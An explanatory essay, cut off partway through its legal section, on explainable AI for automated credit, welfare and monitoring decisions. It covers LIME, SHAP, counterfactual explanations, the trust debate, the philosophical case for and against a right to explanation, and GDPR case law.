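# Explainable AI and trust in automated monitoring and decisions: why explanations are demanded and what they cannot do

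## Automated monitoring, explanations and trust: the basic ideas

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for showing why software produced a given output. Much of the interest in it comes from the use of software to judge people. An automated decision system makes or largely determines a decision about a person. An automated monitoring system watches, records or rates what people do, and its ratings often feed into decisions. Legal definitions of these systems differ. A widely held view is that people can trust such systems only if somebody explains the decisions to them. Critics of that view would rather have models simple enough to read, proof of good performance, or the power to get a decision changed. Some suspect that explanations mislead as often as they inform.

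Credit is the oldest and most familiar case. A bank's software turns an application into a score, and the bank refuses everyone below a threshold. A welfare agency may use software to flag some claims as possible fraud, and an investigator then opens a file on the claimant. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms log how quickly people work and how many jobs they turn down, and a worker whose rating falls low enough can lose the account. Each case involves an affected person, whom the decision is about, and an operator, the company or public body that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions. Often there is also a staff user, the employee who sees the output and chooses whether to follow it.

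People often cannot tell how an automated system reached its result. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons for this. The first is secrecy. A bank, for example, may hide its formula from competitors and from applicants who would game it. The second is lack of expertise, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is complexity. A machine-learning model can combine its inputs through millions of numbers set during training, and a person who read them all would still not find the reason for a result.

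The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends this point from single algorithms to the governance of AI. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that building explanations into a system can help with complexity and lack of expertise, but that secrecy is hard to remedy, and removing it is sometimes undesirable. If a bank keeps a one-line formula secret, the formula is as opaque to the applicant as any neural network.

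### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three facts: yearly income in thousands, number of late payments, and the percentage of their credit limit they are using.

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 8 × late payments − 0.4 × credit use

The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The average applicant earns 36 thousand, has half a late payment and uses 40% of their credit limit, for a score of 50 + 18 − 4 − 16 = 48. One applicant earns 30 thousand, has two late payments and uses 45% of the limit. Their score is 50 + 15 − 16 − 18 = 31, so the bank refuses the loan.

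Anyone who can multiply can follow this model from start to finish. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." An applicant might still want something shorter than the formula, and there are two common ways to provide it.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, Lundberg and Lee's rule multiplies each input's weight by the applicant's value minus the average value. Income contributes 0.5 × (30 − 36) = −3 points, late payments −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12, and credit use −0.4 × (45 − 40) = −2. These add up to −17, the difference between the applicant's score of 31 and the average score of 48.

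A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The applicant is 9 points short. Cutting credit use from 45% to 22.5% would add those 9 points. Having no late payments would also be enough, since it would raise the score to 47. Removing only one late payment would not be enough, since it would raise the score only to 39.

| Input | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Attribution (points) | Value that would, alone, bring approval |
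|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 36 | 30 | −3 | 48 |
| Late payments | 0.5 | 2 | −12 | 0 |
| Credit use (%) | 40 | 45 | −2 | 22.5 |
| Score | 48 | 31 | −17 | |

Both explanations are correct, but they concern different gaps. The attribution accounts for the 17 points between this applicant and the average one, while the counterfactuals show how to close the 9 points between this applicant and the threshold. The attribution gives credit use the smallest share of the three inputs, so an applicant who receives only this explanation could easily conclude that credit use hardly matters, even though it is probably the easiest input to change.

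### How the methods work on an opaque model

An opaque model has no short list of weights to read, but anyone with access to it can feed it inputs and record the outputs. The best-known explanation methods need little more than that. They produce "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate procedure generates after the model has given its output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, contrasts these with models that are interpretable by design, and also distinguishes local methods, which explain a single output, from global ones, which describe the model as a whole. The three methods below are local. Whether their explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what produced the output, has to be tested by experiment.

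LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The idea is that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To apply it to the loan, an analyst would make up some thousands of applicants who resemble the refused one, with incomes a little above and below 30 thousand, one late payment or three, credit use of 38% or 51%. The analyst runs them all through the opaque model and records the scores. Then comes the fitting of a simple model, normally a weighted sum, to those scores, with the closest lookalikes counting most. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

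Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z runs over the made-up applicants, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the real applicant. The squared term is the error of the simple model g on each made-up applicant. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for instance by capping how many inputs the explanation may mention. The weights in g are the explanation.

With no cap on the inputs, this procedure would recover the bank's weights of 0.5, −8 and −0.4, because the formula applies the same weights everywhere. Suppose instead that the bank takes off 6 more points from anyone who has both two or more late payments and credit use above 42%. Now the score drops suddenly at 42%. If the made-up applicants fall on both sides of that line, LIME will give credit use a steeper weight than −0.4, and how much steeper depends on how widely the analyst draws the neighbourhood.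 The method takes little computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain the output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's method. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players, with the inputs as the players and the score as the payout. Begin with the average score, 48, as if nothing were known about the applicant. Reveal the late payments, and the score falls to 36. Reveal the income and it falls to 33; reveal the credit use and it reaches 31. The drop at each step belongs to the input just revealed. With the bank's original formula the order makes no difference. With the extra 6-point penalty it does, since the penalty strikes only once both late payments and high credit use are on the table, and whichever comes later takes the blame. The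 Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. If unknown inputs take their average values, the 6 points split evenly, so late payments get −15, credit use −5 and income −3. These values add up to the new gap of −23, but they don't show that the penalty required both facts at once.

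Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to assign additive shares that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, its share must not go down. They also showed that LIME, with its usual hand-picked settings, breaks at least one of these conditions, but that with a particular choice of weights its fitting procedure computes Shapley values. Three inputs make 8 possible sets, but thirty make more than a billion, so for most models SHAP estimates the values from a sample. The estimates also commonly assume that the inputs vary independently, which income and credit use surely do not.

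Counterfactual search goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose own example is an applicant refused on an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan on £45,000. Training a model means holding the data still and adjusting the model's numbers until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this round: they hold the model still and adjust the applicant. For the refused loan, the search looks for an altered applicant x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

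λ × (f(x′) − 40)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises scores far from the target of 40, and d measures the distance between the altered applicant and the real one, x. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

The result then depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread across the population (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results, which tends to produce explanations that alter only a few inputs. Suppose the typical spread is 10 thousand for income and 15 points for credit use. Cutting credit use by 22.5 points is then a distance of 1.5 and raising income by 18 thousand is a distance of 1.8, so the search selects the cut. If the typical spread of incomes were 15 thousand, the raise would be a distance of only 1.2 and the advice would be to raise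 income instead, even though the applicant and the bank's formula were the same.

A search with no constraints on its inputs can also return impossible values, such as an applicant with 0.875 late payments. Wachter and colleagues found this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The first counterfactuals gave race fractional and even negative values. When they restricted race to the two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. One also raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5. These results clearly show that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

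### Explanation, justification, recourse and control

People who demand an "explanation" of a decision often also want something else, and the case of a refused applicant shows how different the two are.

- An explanation is an account of what produced the refusal: two late payments cost this applicant 12 points against the average.
- A justification is a reason why the refusal is right, for example evidence that people with such a record usually fail to repay.
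- A rationalisation is a reason that the bank gives because it sounds acceptable although it did not produce the decision, such as "employment stability", which the formula does not contain.
- Recourse consists of steps towards a better decision next time, here cutting credit use to 22.5% and applying again.
- Contestation is a challenge to the past decision as wrong, as when the applicant shows that both late payments belong to another customer and asks the bank to reverse the refusal.
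- Control is the power to change, stop or reverse a decision or a system, which a loan officer has if the bank allows approvals below 40, and a regulator has if it can order the bank to drop the score.

It is easy to confuse explanation with justification. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A model may rely on proxies that predict repayment well without causing it, so even a faithful account of the model may not explain why the applicant is not creditworthy. Martens and colleagues use the "employment stability" example to illustrate an unfaithful explanation. It becomes a rationalisation when the bank chooses it because it sounds respectable.

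Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly than here, for the question of whether an operator may defensibly use a model on a population. Their distinction between recourse and contestation is more useful for the individual case. An applicant seeking recourse assumes that the decision was sound and asks how to meet the standard in future, which presupposes a cooperative setting. An applicant contesting a past decision suspects an error, and the setting is adversarial because the bank may have reasons not to help find it.

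Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions and plan for better ones, as well as understand them. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactuals useful for contesting tend to be useless for planning, and vice versa, because people contest decisions based on things they cannot change, such as race, but plan around things they can. In the loan example, the applicant cannot undo a late payment, so "no late payments" offers little recourse, but it is excellent grounds for contesting the decision if the entries are false. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. If only one of the two late payments were an error, the applicant would have good cause for a review but would still lose it, at 39.

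### How explanation became a research programme

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the concept of explainable AI to a proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1958 and the abbreviation XAI to van Lent and colleagues in 2004. Expert systems, programs that applied rules written by hand, appeared between those dates. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes MYCIN, a system of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could answer their questions about its advice and reasoning. Explaining its advice was fairly easy because the chain of rules was itself the explanation, but systems built with machine learning lack such a chain.

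The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, provided the push that made XAI a field of its own. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The call assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and it aimed to fund options across the range from most accurate to most explainable. It listed LIME among the promising directions and suggested going further, with story generation that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

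### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The key word in DARPA's aim is "appropriately". Trust is an attitude, a person's confidence that a system or an organisation will perform as it should. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) similarly limits trust to confidence and predictability, leaving aside the emotional side of trust between people. Trustworthiness is whether the system or organisation actually performs as it should. Reliance is behaviour, what people do with the output. The three often diverge. A loan officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow a score without trusting it, and a bank can raise its customers' trust with a friendlier letter without changing the quality of the score.

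Well-placed trust rises and falls with the reliability of the trusted system or body. If the bank's score judges nine in ten salaried applicants correctly but only six in ten of the self-employed, an officer whose trust is well placed follows the score for the salaried and looks harder at the self-employed. An officer who follows it for everyone will often show overreliance, which means following an output when it is wrong. Ignoring a correct output is also a mistake. A finding that explanations increase trust is therefore good news only if the system deserved more trust.

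Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to put it into use. Atf and Lewis discuss a contrast between "trust enforcement", where the operator presents selected information to create trust, and "trust empowerment", where people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves how much to trust.

Researchers often study explanations when their goal is trust, partly for convenience. *Contextual Trust* (2023) quotes a 2018 survey of the field by Došilović and colleagues, who found trust "hard to formalize and quantify" and observed that researchers usually adopt interpretability and explainability as intermediate goals. *Contextual Trust* objects that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, so progress towards these intermediate goals may not increase trust.

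### Who the explanation is for

DARPA wrote its call with an end user in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation and must decide what to do with it. Gunning (2017), the programme's manager, lists what this user wants to know in his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The list suits someone who uses the system at work, such as the loan officer, who needs to know whether this particular 31 is a mistake and can disregard it.

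The refused applicant has no such option. The bank acts on the score, so whether the applicant relies on it hardly matters. An affected person can use an account, in terms a layperson can follow, of what counted against them, and a way to do better or to object. Martens and colleagues give a SHAP chart sent to a non-technical customer as an example of an explanation that fails its reader.

An auditor, whether inside the bank or from a regulator, needs the data, the documentation and the record of outcomes as well as the explanations. Each explanation of a refusal may look reasonable even if the bank turns down one group far more often than another. The public mostly wants to know whether the bank should be using the system at all. Huang and Grote compare this with public trust in science, where experts do the checking and everyone else is entitled to the assurance that somebody competent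 has done it.

An explanation that helps one audience can harm another. Telling an applicant the exact income that would have brought approval helps them but, as Martens and colleagues note, also reveals the bank's threshold. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the literature review that DARPA's programme produced, reports that people overestimate how well they understand things, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. An applicant may therefore feel that an explanation has helped them understand a decision when it has not.

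According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), XAI methods have so far mostly helped developers find faults in their own models. DARPA's call did not name developers as its target. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them atheist. A developer who sees this knows to clean the data.

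## The case that trust requires explanations

Developers can use explanations to clean up their data, but the public demands them for other reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, write that advocates hope explanations will restore some of the agency that automated decisions take away, help people navigate the rules and know when to object, and make the systems easier to regulate. Wachter and colleagues add that trust is essential for society to accept such decisions.

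Gaining people's acceptance is a weak basis for a duty to explain. A bank that wants customers to accept its score has a commercial reason to explain it, but it wrongs nobody if it finds a cheaper way to persuade them. Philosophers who defend a right to explanation go further, arguing that operators owe affected people an explanation and that people who trust without one are only guessing.

### Knowing the rules that govern you

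The most influential argument comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and sets three tests for that limit. It must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. It must impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

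The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to say what an institution's rules should be, plan around the existing ones, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In the loan example, a customer might object to a proposal to count credit use, pay down a card before applying, or complain that somebody else's late payments are on the file. A customer who has no idea what the bank counts can't do any of this.

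Her example of the opposite condition is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge or the rules. Her modern example is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

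Vredenburgh applies the right only to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, because these coerce them or control goods they can hardly do without. She argues that power in such hierarchies is legitimate only if people can conform to the rules and get mistakes corrected.

Such institutions owe people something quite different from what XAI methods produce. Vredenburgh asks them for the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, and for an account of what generally brings about the outcome the rule rewards. She calls the rule and reasons together a normative explanation, which is close to what the previous section called a justification. The refused applicant would learn that the bank penalises late payments, why it thinks it should, and what tends to make people able to repay. A feature attribution of −12 points supplies none of this. A good part of the best-known case for a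 right to explanation is therefore a case for a right to justification.

Evidence of wrongdoing is not enough if the person who has it cannot recognize it. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, all involving personality tests, and got none of them. No employer ever gave him an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that basis. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in the father's position would have recognized the evidence. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score will probably not know that the employer is using the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, let alone that the proxy is doubtful, unless the employer gives its reasons.

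Vredenburgh finds the third test, cost, the hardest to meet. Accurate explanations of a complex system are too hard for most people to use, simple ones may leave out what matters, and tailoring one to each person would be prohibitively expensive. She answers that operators need only describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free experts to help them, much as welfare claimants once had caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to call to find out which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees hundreds of such cases can also spot patterns that a single claimant could not.

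She concedes that some systems allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate summaries. If the stakes are high and such a system imposes harms or withholds entitlements, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to conform. If the system distributes benefits, such as jobs, a rougher explanation can be enough, as long as it leaves all competitors equally well placed.

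### Why monitoring sharpens the demand

People under automated monitoring may not know that anyone is making a decision about them, whereas a loan applicant does. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, mention the traveller whom an algorithm picks out for extra screening at a security checkpoint. This traveller did not knowingly submit anything. A benefit claimant whose file a fraud model has flagged is in the same position and has none of the abilities Vredenburgh describes. Having never seen the standard, the claimant cannot comment on it, adjust to it, or notice that the agency has misapplied it.

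They also cannot leave, because nobody can take a benefit claim to a rival welfare office or choose a different tax authority. A shopper who dislikes being tracked by a loyalty scheme can go to another shop, and the fear of losing customers gives the shop's owners some reason to treat them well. Work platforms fall somewhere in between, since a driver can quit, but only by giving up the income.

Monitoring also raises a difficulty that credit does not, because an agency that publishes the signs it uses to spot fraud teaches fraudsters how to avoid detection. If a bank tells people what makes borrowers able to repay, those who act on the advice become better borrowers, which is Vredenburgh's answer to the worry that people will game the rules. A sensible compromise would be for the agency to publish its standard (what counts as an overpayment and how it calculates one) but withhold the cues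 it uses to choose which files to investigate first.

Publishing the standard alone can help people contest decisions. Vredenburgh cites an Australian system that estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars in six months and claims benefits for the other six. The system would assign 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the picker earned nothing, and the picker would receive a debt notice. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could contest their notices without an explanation of how the system had processed their own file.

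### Why authority must give reasons

The idea that people with power over others must give reasons is much older than computers, and courts are the usual example. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines what different theories of fair procedure would require when software assists a judge. Explanations matter under all of these theories, but for different reasons, and the theories differ sharply on whether an explanation has to be faithful.

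In one family of theories, explanations are valuable because they correct errors. In the economic version, which goes back to the legal scholar Richard Posner, a procedure is worth having if it saves more than it costs. Suppose explaining each decision costs a court 10 dollars and exposes a 500-dollar mistake in one case out of a hundred. The court then spends 10 dollars per case to save an average of 5, so it should stop explaining its decisions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would object that the litigant in that one case had a right to win and has suffered a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot cancel. But even Dworkin did not think people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left the amount to spend on avoiding such harms to democratic decision. In both versions, an unfaithful explanation is nearly worthless because it leads the litigant to look for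 the mistake in the wrong place.

On the dignity-based view, a litigant is a person to reason with, and deciding about people without telling them why treats them as objects, even if the decision is correct. To take part, a person needs reasons to answer, and human judges also state reasons without disclosing the psychology behind them. Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore think this view is compatible with giving a plausible approximation of what the software did.

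Relational theories focus on what people infer about their standing from how an institution treats them. Psychological research going back to the 1980s found that people care about fair treatment whether or not they win, and one influential explanation is that they see it as a sign that the authority values them. On this view, explanations matter because they give people a voice, meaning a chance to put their view to someone who listens. Such explanations must above all be understandable, and again they need not be faithful.

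The two views on which explanation has value in itself are also the ones that could approve of a warm, clear and false account of a discriminatory system. Metikoš and van Domselaar see this danger and call such explanations "procedural sedatives". They keep the relational concern for people with little money, time or expertise, but require faithful explanations of the individual case, using simpler models if necessary. That seems right, but respect alone then no longer justifies the demand for explanations, because the requirement of faithfulness comes from the need to catch errors.

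### Trust worth having

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is worth having only when people can judge who deserves it. A public that trusted everyone would be easy to cheat. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) argues that developers of algorithms have a moral duty to make people's trust warranted, not merely to increase it.

Cheon adds that a good record is not enough to deserve trust. A trustworthy party must be responsive as well as competent, meaning that it treats other people's reliance on it as a reason to do what they are counting on. The organisation around a piece of software can be responsive, even though the software itself cannot. Similarly, a pill can deserve trust even if nobody knows how it works, because people have tested it and know when to take it. But people expect decisions about persons to come from a fair process as well as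 produce a good result, and Cheon thinks that opacity stops anyone from checking whether the process was fair. This last claim is too strong. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's reply that auditors can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes without any explanation of the model. That method would detect discrimination between groups, but not a mistake in one person's file.

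Kim and Routledge build a more detailed argument on O'Neill's work on medical consent. Doctors can never tell a patient everything in advance, so O'Neill thought it hopeless to make consent depend on complete information. Kim and Routledge propose that asking for consent is more like making a promise, in that it invites the other person to trust that the asker will follow the rules when something unforeseen happens. A company whose model keeps learning likewise cannot tell customers at sign-up what it will later infer about them. Customers need some evidence that the company's invitation to trust it is sincere, and the company provides that evidence by being ready to explain afterwards.

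The company therefore owes a remedial explanation to anyone it has harmed. Kim and Routledge's example is a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. The company also owes an updating explanation, on request, to people it has not harmed, because people should adjust their trust to the evidence and cannot do so if they learn nothing new.

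Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. This leaves a gap in their argument where monitoring is most worrying, because tax authorities and fraud investigators do not ask for consent. In these cases, the right has to depend on Vredenburgh's argument, which is strongest where people have no choice.

### Explicability in the ethics codes

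Codes of AI ethics turned these ideas into a principle. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared existing sets of AI principles in 2019 and found that they shared the four principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, "explicability". The European Commission's expert group made explicability one of the four principles of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the same year, and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI includes transparency and explainability.

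According to Cheon, Floridi's principle combines intelligibility, an answer to how the system works, with accountability, an answer to who is responsible for the way it works. This combination helps to explain why the principle was so easy to agree on, but an organization can meet one requirement without the other. A welfare agency could name the official responsible for its fraud model even though nobody understands the model, or it could publish the full model without naming anyone responsible for it.

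The codes also leave it unclear how binding the principle is. Cheon suggests reading it, like the principles of medical ethics, as a duty that holds unless something weightier overrides it. A hospital could then choose a more accurate but opaque model for diagnosis, but it would need a good reason. This claim is more modest than the slogan that people can trust only what somebody has explained to them.

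### Do the arguments ask too much?

Critics of a right to explanation tend to accept that explanations can be useful but deny that anyone has a general claim to them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, begins with what an explanation would have to contain. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. Such a history may be a sign of careful borrowing, or it may merely correlate with wealth. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know which of these the bank had in mind, as well as which factor it used.

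Taylor then raises three problems. For complex models, there may be no reliable way to find the factors that made the difference. A model also has no reasons to give, any more than a cloud has reasons for raining. Finally, the right would subject institutions that automate to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor would rather judge systems by their outcomes, and considers it reason enough to act if a system keeps favouring the rich.

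The second problem looks the least serious. Vredenburgh wants reasons from the bank, which chose the model and the data and can be asked to defend both. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret too, but a right to explanation is meant to end that secrecy. As for unequal scrutiny, Vredenburgh's right covers any unavoidable hierarchy, including Josef K.'s court, and not just algorithms, so she can accept equal standards and call for higher ones for everyone. (The related charge, that critics of opaque models hold machines to a standard human judges do not meet, belongs to the debate over proven performance.) The first problem remains, and only tests of actual explanations can settle how serious it is.

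Judging a system by its outcomes also has limits, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can protect individual autonomy. An applicant refused because another customer's late payments were recorded as hers would not discover the error from an audit showing that the bank refuses men and women at the same rate.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further than Taylor. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of getting what people want from it. They also argue that its defenders have no good grounds for demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable science policy. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The dispute is partly about how often an explanation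 reveals what an audit or a routine review would have missed, because Vredenburgh's first test requires a widespread interest. Her best reply is that people cannot tell beforehand whether their case is one of the rare ones, which is a reason to let everyone ask for an explanation.

Other critics doubt that affected people could use the explanations they received. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting an explanation of an algorithm correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field, which lay people mostly lack. The philosopher Scott Robbins similarly argued that a credit applicant who learns they were refused because their debt was too high relative to their income cannot judge whether that reason was fair. Robbins concluded that explanations should go to the person using the algorithm.

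Vredenburgh proposes free experts to address this problem. They may be the most important part of her proposal, because without them the right would mainly benefit people who, like Behm, have a lawyer in the family. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations require less expertise, since children learn to reason this way between about five and twelve. But they are pessimistic about using these explanations to get a decision revoked, and suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

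### Other grounds for the right

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), argue that self-advocacy does not justify a general right to explanations. They say that explanations useful for self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking, and that meeting those conditions makes decisions less accurate when the criteria can't be fixed in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. This applies to people as well as machines, so a general right would make many decisions worse. They would still require full explanations where legality, fairness or trust calls for them.

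Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, base the objection to opaque systems on decision-makers' duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Huang and Grote also count Dishaw (2025) among those who look for something more basic than self-advocacy. Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision, so evidence that the model works well across the population would not be enough.

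Seth Lazar's argument for explanations is political. In Taylor's summary, Lazar holds that automated systems intensify existing relations of power, and that the people in whose name an institution exercises power must be able to find out whether it does so legitimately. Good results do not remove this requirement, because people who merely benefit from a power they cannot inspect are not governing themselves. The argument fits a tax authority better than a bank, because a tax authority acts in the public's name. Under this argument, the explanation goes to the public, so an individual claimant may get nothing from it that helps with their own case.

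Buijsman argues that current methods cannot explain opaque models well enough to meet these demands, and that a strict requirement would keep such models out of high-stakes decisions. But people are owed an explanation of the decision rather than the model. Buijsman therefore concludes that the model may help in other ways if an official can reach and defend the decision without citing its output, but that uses in which the model in effect decides and a person only checks should be avoided.

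### Three claims to keep apart

Defenders of explanation often move between three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that operators owe people an explanation. On the dignity-based view, and on Lazar's, this is true even if no one's trust rises and no decision changes, so an experiment showing that explanations do not change trust would not refute it. Vredenburgh's version is more open to empirical challenge because she derives the duty from what explanations enable people to do. If people cannot do those things even with expert help, the duty loses its basis.

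The second claim is that explanations are a means to trust. If this means that explanations make people more trusting, experiments can test it directly. O'Neill's standard is harder to meet because it requires that trust be well placed. An explanation that makes a bad fraud model look reasonable fails that standard, even if claimants like it.

The third claim is that explanations help to correct errors. They can do so only if the explanation is faithful, a reader can use it to find the mistake, and somebody has the power to reverse the decision. Vredenburgh stresses the last condition. A claimant who learns why an agency refused a benefit cannot act on the reason if there is no appeal, though an appeal is of little use to claimants who cannot tell whether they have grounds for one.

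## What the law requires to be explained

European data protection law ties explanations closely to the ability to object. Article 22 of the main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

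Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone subject to such a decision ask the operator for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's highest court settled the question in a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

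### The phone contract

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused to let the claimant, CK, take out or extend a mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from a separate firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

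The firm had given CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not tell from it how the firm had arrived at her score. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example told its applicant that it had given income, late payments and credit use equal weight. This would be false, but the applicant could not tell that from the statement. The statement would also be hard to interpret, because a thousand in income and one late payment are not comparable units.

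CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so on the ground that the firm had already met its duty, although the firm had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out what exactly the firm should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

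- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for instance, the age bands).

With these four items, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

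The Vienna court wanted a way to check the information CK had received. That information, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if operators could supply incorrect information unchecked. It referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg in 2022.

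### What the Court of Justice held

The Luxembourg judges first compared the wording of Article 15 across languages. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian to "relevant". The Czech and Polish versions refer to "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The judges treated the versions as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people state their view on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

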